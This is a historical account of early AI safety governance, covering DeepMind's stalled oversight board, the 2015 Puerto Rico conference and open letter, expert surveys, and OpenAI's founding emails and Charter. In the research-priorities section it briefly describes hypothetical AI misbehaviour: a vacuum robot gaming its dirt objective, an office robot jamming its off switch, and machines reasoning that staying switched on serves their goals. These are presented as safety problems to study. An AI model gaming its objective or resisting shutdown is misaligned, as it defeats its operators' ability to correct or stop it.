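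Bostrom defended the silence. He said the board was there for long-term questions, so setting it up well mattered more than setting it up quickly. He could not think of another case in which a small group had joined a large company and created a mechanism to regulate how that company used its inventions. This is a reasonable defence of a slow start, but it does less to excuse the secrecy, because nobody outside could tell whether the board was working carefully or did not exist. Meanwhile, DeepMind's research was moving quickly. Two months after that press conference, AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in the world, a result that most researchers had expected to take another ten years.

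### A health panel and an ethics research unit

DeepMind created two publicly visible bodies that people sometimes confuse with the safety board, but neither had any authority over AGI.

The first was a panel to review DeepMind Health, the part of the company that worked with British public hospitals. It first met in June 2016, and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Its members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Eileen Burbidge, who chaired the technology industry body Tech City UK. Suleyman said members would be unpaid, have no contracts, and be free to speak publicly about what they found.

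On paper, the panel was more independent than the safety board ever became. DeepMind had invited its members to publish findings that could embarrass the company. The University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, by one of the people who did this work, argued that laws can only set a minimum standard and that large organisations find ways around complicated laws, so this kind of scrutiny could push a company to do better than the law required. But the panel could only publish. It could not stop a project, and its existence depended on the company it reviewed. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its main health team would move into Google, and the change brought the panel to an end.

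The second body, DeepMind Ethics & Society, was a research unit. Legassick and Harding announced it on 3 October 2017 in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017), arguing that technology is not neutral and that the people who make it must take responsibility for its effects on society. Temperton wrote in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* (2017) that it combined full-time employees and outside fellows. *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (New York Post, 2017) listed the six fellows: Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the computer scientist Edward Felten, the climate negotiator Christiana Figueres, and James Manyika of the consulting firm McKinsey.

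The fellows gave advice but had no vote on what DeepMind built or how Google used it. The unit studied the effect of AI on society in general, a much broader subject than the control of AGI. The circle of people involved was small. Bostrom, who had defended DeepMind's silence about its safety board in January, was one of the company's advisers by October.

### Project Mario

The founders had moved on from assembling eminent guests and were privately negotiating with Google over who would control DeepMind, an effort known as Project Mario. The details of the proposed board and the sums below come from Mallaby's book. He had access to Hassabis, so the book is well informed about DeepMind's side but probably less so about Google's. The LessWrong reviewer found most of it carefully researched but caught a few slips, such as "Oxford's Future of Life Institute" for the Future of Humanity Institute.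 *The Wall Street Journal* independently reported the general aim of the talks and their failure.

#### Nine seats

One proposal was a board of nine people. DeepMind would supply three, Alphabet three, and the remaining three would be independent. (Alphabet had become the parent company of both Google and DeepMind in a reorganisation in 2015.)

How much power this would have given outsiders depends on the voting rules. Suppose a simple majority of five votes was enough. If Alphabet wanted to sell a new system and DeepMind wanted to hold it back, each side would start with three votes and need two more. Unless someone from Alphabet or DeepMind switched sides, the independent members would decide the outcome.

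The three independent members would matter far less when DeepMind and Alphabet agreed, because the two companies' six votes would be enough to overrule them even if decisions needed a two-thirds majority. The independent members could block a decision by themselves only if it required at least seven of the nine votes.

The design therefore addressed the danger the founders had in mind, a parent company overriding a laboratory that cared about safety. It offered little protection if the laboratory became reckless or gradually came to share its owner's commercial interests. Much would also have depended on who chose the independent members, the weakness Suleyman had acknowledged in the original board.

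By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract. Most of a term sheet is usually not legally binding, so the founders could not yet enforce the deal. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in the reorganisation, objected.

The LessWrong reviewer found Pichai "a bit myopic" in Mallaby's scenes from around 2017, when Pichai and Hassabis were at odds. The reviewer thought Google's founders understood the future of AI better but were no longer active enough in the company to counter Pichai's focus on the near term. Pichai's objection is understandable, though, because Google had paid about $650 million for DeepMind. Under the proposal, Alphabet would still own the laboratory but hold a third of the votes on a board that could overrule it.

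#### Five billion dollars to leave

The founders also drew up a plan to leave, for which they wanted $5 billion. Hoffman, one of the two men whom Mallaby accuses of double-crossing Hassabis after the SpaceX meeting, pledged $1 billion of it.

The sum was more than seven times what Google had paid for the company, and Hoffman's pledge covered only a fifth of it. Google also owned all of DeepMind, so the founders could resign and take willing colleagues with them, but they could not legally take the company without Google's consent. The plan was probably most useful as a threat, because much of DeepMind's value to Google lay in its researchers, who were free to resign.

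Leaving Google would have ended its control over DeepMind, but it would not necessarily have given independent overseers any power. Investors who put in billions normally expect a return and a say in how the company is run. Unless the founders had written a safety board into the new company's constitution, DeepMind would only have gone from one commercial owner to several.

#### A "global interest company"

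The most ambitious plan was to turn DeepMind into what the founders called a "global interest company". The name echoes the "community interest company", a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit the public, which limits how much money owners can take out. *The Wall Street Journal*, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), said the founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on.

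Under British company law, a shareholder with most of the votes can normally remove a company's directors, so an owner that disagrees with its subsidiary's board can replace it unless another agreement prevents this. A typical nonprofit has no owner with that power. If DeepMind had become a nonprofit, its directors could have refused a request from Alphabet and kept their jobs, and any outsiders among them would have had real authority for the first time.

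Even then, Alphabet would have had considerable influence over DeepMind, because it could have refused to fund experiments without needing the power to dismiss the directors. DeepMind needed enormous amounts of computing power, which was a large part of why Hassabis had sold to Google.

#### The collapse

None of these designs took effect, and according to Mallaby the project had collapsed by 2019. Suleyman had been the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, although the LessWrong reviewer concluded from the book that he lacked the political skill to get one. In August 2019 he was on leave. Turner and Bergen (2019), in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*, connected this with controversy over some of the projects he had led in the company's applied division, whose work included health and energy. His leave is therefore a poor basis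 for concluding that he lost his position by demanding a board.

A simpler explanation for the failure is that the founders were bargaining after they had sold the company. In January 2014, at least two of the world's richest companies wanted DeepMind, and the founders could refuse to sell. They used that position to get a promise of a safety board, apparently without settling who would sit on it. After the sale, Alphabet could keep full control by not signing anything.

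The talks seem to have lasted longer than Mallaby's account suggests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call in April 2021 that the effort to win more autonomy was over. He said that an ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review the company's research and its applications.

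## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference, its open letter and the objections it met

In January 2015, a year after selling their company to Google, DeepMind's three founders helped to organise a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a new Boston organisation run almost entirely by volunteers, with the physicist Max Tegmark as president. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders and an early investor in DeepMind, paid for the conference. It drew 79 people, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), compared with four at MIRI's first research workshop a little over two years earlier. Many of those at the conference built AI for a living.

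### Four days in San Juan

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers wanted to identify research that would help people gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. They invited no journalists and barred anyone from repeating a speaker's remarks without permission, so the head of an AI company could talk about losing control of a machine without the press reporting it.

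The programme ran from the evening of 2 January to lunchtime on 5 January, with long breaks for discussion. One session dealt with jobs and the economy, and another with who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Sunday was about human-level AI. In the morning Hassabis and others discussed how and when people might build it. The organisers left questions about what would happen next, and whether machines would have goals, for an afternoon session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks there, and the panel included Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg. This subject, which MIRI had worked on for more than a decade, got one of the five sessions, plus an overview talk by Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

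The guests included most of the people then working on AI safety, among them Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey of FHI. They met Google's chief lawyer, as well as Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society for AI researchers.

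### A letter that sceptics could sign

An open letter followed within a week. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), dates the letter to 11 January and reports more than 70 initial signatories. By the end of the year 8,600 people had signed, and the total later passed 11,000.

The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily and its effect on society would probably grow, so researchers should study how to gain its benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

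Hardly anyone could object to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which helps to explain the range of people who signed it. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and Omohundro signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. LeCun and Etzioni later became prominent critics of the idea that superintelligence threatens humanity. The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and it mentions pitfalls without specifying them. A lawyer thinking of driverless cars and Yudkowsky, thinking of human extinction, could both sign without accepting each other's reasons.

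*The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) shows how the two sets of concerns fitted together. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Cambridge centre and attended the conference, wrote first about the part trading algorithms played in the stock market crash of May 2010, and then about human-level AI, which he thought was at least decades away. He argued that people would need those decades and should start with the systems they already had.

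The letter is good evidence that leading AI researchers wanted work on reliable, controllable systems, but weak evidence of how many feared superintelligence. Some readers still took it as a sign of that fear. Musk, who promised $10 million for research, said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," although the letter never uses the phrase "AI safety".

### The research priorities document

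The letter referred readers to a longer document with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), for research problems and named none itself. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drew on comments from people at the conference and divided the work into short-term and long-term parts.

The short-term part covers economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. Its questions include which jobs will be automated first, who pays when a driverless car kills someone, and whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them. Russell and colleagues sorted the computer science into verification, validity, security and control, and used the same four headings for the long-term part.

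"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" defines verification as proving that a system meets a formal requirement, and sums it up as "Did I build the system right?" Its example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its makers checked mathematically against a precise description of what it should do. Learning machines are harder to verify because their designers know only part of the environment in which they will operate. In the long term, a machine that rewrites itself would have to prove its new version safe, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem means that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that a similar system is reliable.

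Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" A proof about an agent shows that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the agent's behaviour meets certain requirements. Such a proof can be correct and still useless if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. An engineer might prove that an office robot keeps the floor clean as long as its camera can see all of it, but the proof no longer applies if somebody moves a filing cabinet and blocks the camera's view. To illustrate a wrong requirement, Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. No proof can rule out a wrong requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

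Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating a system, for example by training software to detect intruders on a network. In the long term, the attack could also come from the AI itself, so security research includes work on "containers", the confinement that Yampolskiy had proposed.

Control covers what to do when the other three have failed: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" A short-term example is how an automated car should return control to its driver. The long-term example is corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off. The office robot that jams its switch to keep earning points is not corrigible, but Russell and colleagues thought researchers could make progress on designing agents that are.

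The document used the same headings for short-term and long-term research, so a specialist in software verification who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still see a use for verification research in the short term, and see how the same skills might matter later. It also quotes a 2008–09 AAAI panel whose members were generally sceptical that an intelligence explosion would happen but still wanted more research on understanding and checking complex systems.

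The case for the long-term part rests on an analogy with home insurance. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and a modest research budget is likewise justified if the chance of AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks is more than negligible. It also assumes that few researchers would confidently call that chance negligible, given how badly experts have judged such things before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This is a sound argument for spending something. But the analogy is imperfect, because homeowners know their policy will pay out after a fire, and nobody knew whether research done in 2015 would apply to the machines eventually built.

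### Where Musk's money went

The institute invited grant applications from 22 January (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*). About 300 researchers and groups asked for a total of $105 million. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners. Kumar describes them as the first recipients of a programme of its kind (2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

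Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder then closely tied to the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000. It thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's records give different totals for the awards. Its annual report says $7.1 million, but the awards listed there add up to about $6.7 million, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. Some budgets probably changed after the announcement.

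The largest award by far was $1.5 million for a research centre on AI strategy and policy under Bostrom. Another 32 awards, averaging just under $150,000, went to research projects, and four paid for conferences and teaching. Among the projects were:

- $342,727 for Russell, to study how to align machines' values with people's
- $250,000 for Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, to study the alignment of superintelligence
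- $200,000 for Dietterich, to study how a learning system can notice that it has met something its designers never anticipated
- $136,918 for Heather Roff of the University of Denver, to study human control of autonomous weapons
- $49,310 for Katja Grace of MIRI, to run AI Impacts, a project on when advanced AI might arrive and what it would do

Kaj Sotala, who had called for this kind of funding in his survey, got $20,000. Only two of the 37 grant titles contain the word "superintelligence". The grants were as broad in scope as the letter and paid many university researchers who had never belonged to the small circle around MIRI and FHI.

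Deep learning, which was transforming AI at the time, was under-represented. GiveWell suggests that one reason was the institute's advice to finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Such sums may not have been worth the paperwork for leading laboratories, and some strong applicants withdrew.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that the grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It had also become more worried about researchers who called their existing work safety research without changing it. These judgements came mostly from Dewey, who had helped to write the research priorities and run the grant programme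 before Open Philanthropy hired him, so they are well informed but not independent. He also said he had little confidence in them because he had not studied the projects in depth.

The letter cost almost nothing and may have influenced much larger funders. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of it, and Russell persuaded the foundation to put similar language into one of its calls for proposals.

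### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was now chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known objection about six weeks after the letter. In an interview that Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) carried on 27 February, he said he was not trying to stop AI from "turning evil", just as he was not "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars".

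The line became famous, but Ng made a better argument in the rest of the interview, reproduced in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse. He said evil machines might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how anyone could work productively on something so distant. He worried more about lost jobs. He did not want to stop others from working on the problem, though. According to Fortune (2016), he told a conference a year later that he did not object to committees on the subject as long as he was not on one.

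Russell answered him in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought the comparison with Mars was unfair, because companies were spending huge sums on making AI more capable, whereas nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars. He suggested that a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

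Russell's reply answers the claim that the problem was too far away. It is a weaker answer to the claim that nobody could usefully work on it yet, since astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody in 2015 knew what an AGI would look like. The best response to that second claim was to find problems that researchers could already study in real systems, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out to do in 2016. Ng's evidence from translation also soon became outdated, because programs got much better at translating by using even more text, without first learning as efficiently as people do.

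"Turning evil" also misdescribed the worry. LeCun made a similar mistake when he argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replied with Omohundro's earlier point that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stay switched on.

### A poll of 80 fellows

Etzioni objected that most experts did not share Bostrom's concern. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had used surveys that he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results from four groups of experts questioned in 2012 and 2013. Etzioni wanted to ask a more select group, so in March 2016 AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for a long record of important work in AI. AAAI gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you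 think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies. Nobody chose the next 10 years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

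Russell had been one of the 54. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Etzioni had never asked anyone about a threat, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. Among the 100 most cited AI researchers, one of the groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was close, and he thought his own respondents' dates were probably too early. Russell and Dafoe argued that Etzioni's reasoning would also have people ignore catastrophic effects of climate change more than 25 years away. They added that his headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

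They were right about the main point, since a question about dates cannot show whether people are worried. But "inevitable" also went beyond the data, because the poll gave respondents no way to say that superintelligence would probably come but might never. The poll did show that 74 of 80 distinguished researchers did not expect superintelligence before 2041. Etzioni's response in November was conciliatory. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not withdraw his conclusion.

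### What larger surveys found

Neither side had asked researchers whether they wanted more work on safety. Grace and colleagues asked them in a 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey went to people who had presented papers in 2015 at NeurIPS and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and 47% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

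*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of a similar group in September and October 2019. Respondents answered the question "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?" on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". This time 68% wanted more.

The two surveys defined safety differently, so the rise in support doesn't necessarily mean that a fifth of the profession was won over in three years. In 2016 safety meant research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, beyond whatever safety comes from making systems more capable, and the examples included long-term risks to human existence. In 2019 it meant making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Almost any engineer wants that, including those who think superintelligence is a fantasy. Zhang and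 colleagues warn that the new definition may explain the rise.

There are other reasons for caution. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than the rest to work at universities and had fewer citations. The question didn't mention trade-offs, so a respondent could want more safety research without wanting less of anything else. Several of the people who ran these surveys were also involved in the debate. Grace had received one of the institute's grants, and Dafoe, who had argued with Etzioni, co-wrote both papers. The 68% still probably reflects broad support for making AI more reliable, much like the support for the open letter.

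O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) took a very different approach in the newest large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* They asked people who had published AI papers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and analysed 4,260 responses. Malicious use came first, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Only 3% named a threat to human existence, and another 4% named alignment and control.

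O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a counter to what they see as AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. They also criticise the framing of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which included questions about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers put it at 10% or more. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as prophets and leave no room for other worries. Grace replied in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that at least one survey should measure whether most researchers take the risk seriously, even if others cover different things.

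The two results are easier to reconcile than the argument suggests, because someone can think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The 3% figure counts only the people who put extinction first, so it doesn't show how many others put it second. O'Donovan and colleagues also got usable answers from only about 4% of the people they invited. They collected those answers in June and July 2024, so even the newest of these surveys records opinions about AI systems that are now more than two years old.

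## OpenAI's founding safety promises, 2015 to 2018

Sam Altman began planning a rival to DeepMind before DeepMind's safety board had met. He ran Y Combinator, a Californian programme that invests in start-ups. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and if AI was coming anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

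The exchange became public because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, the laboratory they went on to found. Each side published emails to support its case, so the record has gaps. But the founders wrote these emails to each other at the time, so the emails are better evidence of what they intended than what they told reporters.

### Altman's first plan

On 24 June Altman sent an outline in which the mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. He called this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest" and added that safety "should be a first-class requirement", meaning that it should rank with the project's main aims.

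Altman proposed to Musk that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman tried to remove two conflicts of interest. Researchers would get a stake in Y Combinator, which could make them rich without tying their earnings to what they built, and whoever ran the team would probably not be one of the five. Musk accepted the proposal, replying "Agree on all."

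The overseers would control the technology instead of advising its owner, which made this plan stronger in one respect than the board DeepMind's founders had obtained. But Altman had picked all five, and four of them were technology billionaires. He proposed no rule for replacing them and no list of things they had to refuse, so the plan would work only if the five were wise and remained so.

Mallaby reports Hassabis's complaint that Musk and Reid Hoffman used what they heard at DeepMind's board meeting to double-cross him. That meeting took place on 14 August, 81 days after Altman's first email and 51 days after Musk had agreed to the outline, so it cannot have given Musk the idea for OpenAI, though he may have learned useful things there about DeepMind's plans. Mallaby told Persuasion that the early talks between Musk and Altman were "all about safety", and about being safer than DeepMind.

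But the emails strengthen another part of the complaint. Musk sat on a board that reviewed DeepMind's confidential plans when he had already backed a plan to reach AGI before Google, DeepMind's owner. If he did not tell Hassabis, that was a serious conflict of interest.

### The missing bylaw

By November Altman planned a different board. In an email of 20 November, which OpenAI (2024) published, he told Musk that the directors would be the two of them and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher and one of Hinton's two students in the 2012 auction. These three would then elect two outsiders. The organisation's internal rules, or bylaws, would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to that requirement.

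Musk replied that day about the project's ties to Y Combinator and about pay, but did not comment on the safety rule. He thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better.

The rule is not in the bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which its lawyers sent to California's attorney general, includes all 11 pages of them. They cover quorums, committees, insurance and grants, and no clause requires consent to a release. The certificate of incorporation instead favors release, stating that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The filing does not include employment contracts, so some version of the rule may have survived in those.

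OpenAI's directors could still have blocked a dangerous release, since the bylaws put all its activities under their direction. Altman's rule would have required researchers to ask them first. Without that rule, a researcher could publish something dangerous before any director had heard of it.

Even if OpenAI had adopted the rule, the directors could have repealed it. They were the organisation's only members, and only members could amend the bylaws or elect and remove directors. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, the earliest tax filings show three directors: Altman, Musk and an employee called Chris Clark. Two directors made a quorum, so any two who agreed could have repealed a safety rule. The board did not include the two outsiders, although Holden Karnofsky, the charity evaluator turned funder, joined in 2017.

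On an early page about its mission, OpenAI still expected "in the long term" to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Almost ten years after Altman's email, a restructuring gave OpenAI's nonprofit the power to halt a model's release, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics.

### The announcement

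OpenAI launched publicly on 11 December 2015. Musk and Altman were co-chairs, Sutskever was research director, and Greg Brockman, who had been chief technology officer at the payments company Stripe, took the same role at OpenAI. The funders, who included Hoffman and DeepMind's early backer Peter Thiel, had committed $1 billion. Musk had pushed for that figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with Google's and Facebook's budgets, and he promised to cover whatever the other funders did not provide.

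In OpenAI's announcement of 11 December 2015, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the text that day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words the next day. OpenAI's own copy (OpenAI, 2015) still has the original date, but the sentence now omits "safely" and ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

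Musk and Altman had each drafted the opening on 8 December, and neither draft contained "safely", so somebody must have added the word in the last three days before the launch. Somebody later removed it, perhaps for style, since the original sentence is clumsy. The word was the only limit on how widely OpenAI proposed to spread the technology.

Apart from that word, the announcement contained no safety procedure. Brockman and Sutskever warned that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", and hoped OpenAI would become a leading institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Their safeguards were nonprofit status and openness. OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

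### Would openness make AI safer?

The founders' theory was a kind of balance of power. Brockman put it most clearly in March 2016, when he wrote in draft answers for a fact-checker at *Wired* that if many agents had "about the same capabilities", they could keep any one bad actor in check. The founders feared that AI would have a single owner. Musk had written a month earlier that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

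Distributing AI widely makes it safer only if no AI is far ahead of the rest, defence is about as easy as attack, and owners can control their AIs. Suppose a thousand people have equally capable AIs and one of them asks for help in making a pathogen. The other 999 offer some protection only if their AIs can detect and treat the disease faster than it spreads. Distribution helps even less with reward hacking, because a thousand cleaning robots with the same faulty reward function will all exploit it in the same way, for example by parking facing the wall.

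Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, made the best-known objection in *Should AI Be Open?*, six days after the launch. He argued that openness would let the least careful developer set the pace. For example, a careful team might be a year ahead of a careless one and need six months for safety tests. It could run the tests and still finish first if it kept its work secret, but if it published everything, the careless team would catch up at once and finish first by skipping the tests.

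This argument is strongest if AI improves so suddenly that nobody can catch up with the leader, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Alexander accepted that openness would have benefits if progress was slow and AI was easy to control, because it would stop anyone from monopolising the technology. But he did not think it wise to bet on those conditions.

Bostrom took a more detailed view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness was mostly good in the short term, but that sharing code and scientific results could later narrow the gap between competitors so much that the leader could not delay for safety without risking its lead. Sharing safety methods and being open about goals seemed helpful in both the short and long term.

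By then the founders had privately conceded much of this. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the published emails, sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever answered within an hour without disputing the argument. He wrote that as AI came closer, it would "make sense to start being less open". The "Open" in the name, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

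OpenAI was partly open about this plan. Brockman told *Wired* that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and OpenAI's mission page allowed for the same thing. But the public had not heard about the recruiting motive. Later in 2016 OpenAI told the US tax authorities that regularly sharing its research was "central to the mission", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Sutskever's email also did not specify who would decide when to stop sharing, or how. Two days after he sent it, the bylaws took effect without the rule that would have given the decision to the board.

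### The 2017 dispute over control

OpenAI's need for money brought the question of control into the open. In 2017, while training a program to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI found that it needed far more computing power than it had planned. That July Sutskever wanted to increase its graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, from 600 to 5,000. He thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Even so, OpenAI later said that it had needed billions of dollars, which donations were unlikely to cover. By the end of the summer Musk and the other founders had agreed that they needed a company that could take investment.

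They disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and, according to a text exchange between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, he wanted 50 to 60% of the company. OpenAI describes this as a demand for "absolute control", but in an email of 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people, and at 16 he would choose only a quarter of them. He added that if everyone else on such a board was against him, "we should probably lose".

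Under Musk's proposal, he would at first have the right to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. Adding a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, or six votes on a board of seven. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. He may well have meant to give up control, but the terms did not require him to.

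Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. On 19 September they were weighing a final commitment, but the next day they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They said Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but he had shown during the negotiation that control was extremely important to him. OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they did not want a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. They also did not understand why Altman wanted the title of chief executive so much, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the prospect of getting rich in two or three years had kept them from raising these concerns sooner.

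Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. The laboratory remained a nonprofit for the time being. In January 2018, Musk argued that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google and proposed folding it into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left in February.

The founders had started OpenAI because they did not trust Page or Hassabis with AGI, and less than two years later they did not fully trust one another with it either. OpenAI had no rule that could settle the matter. As of late August 2017, its registration listed Musk, Altman and Clark as directors, so Brockman and Sutskever apparently had no vote. They could still turn down Musk's terms, and this worked because Musk needed them and could not easily replace them.

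### The Charter, clause by clause

In April 2018, two months after Musk's departure, OpenAI published a Charter setting out the principles it would follow until AGI arrived. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which ties the term to jobs instead of general mental ability. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so.

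The principles come under four headings. Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the good of all and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". This was a quiet change from 2015, when the founders wanted to distribute the technology itself. A company can spread benefits widely while keeping the AI on its own computers, as Sutskever's email had implied. OpenAI also declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and backers. A fiduciary duty is normally a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, which that person can enforce in court, but humanity cannot go to court to enforce this one.

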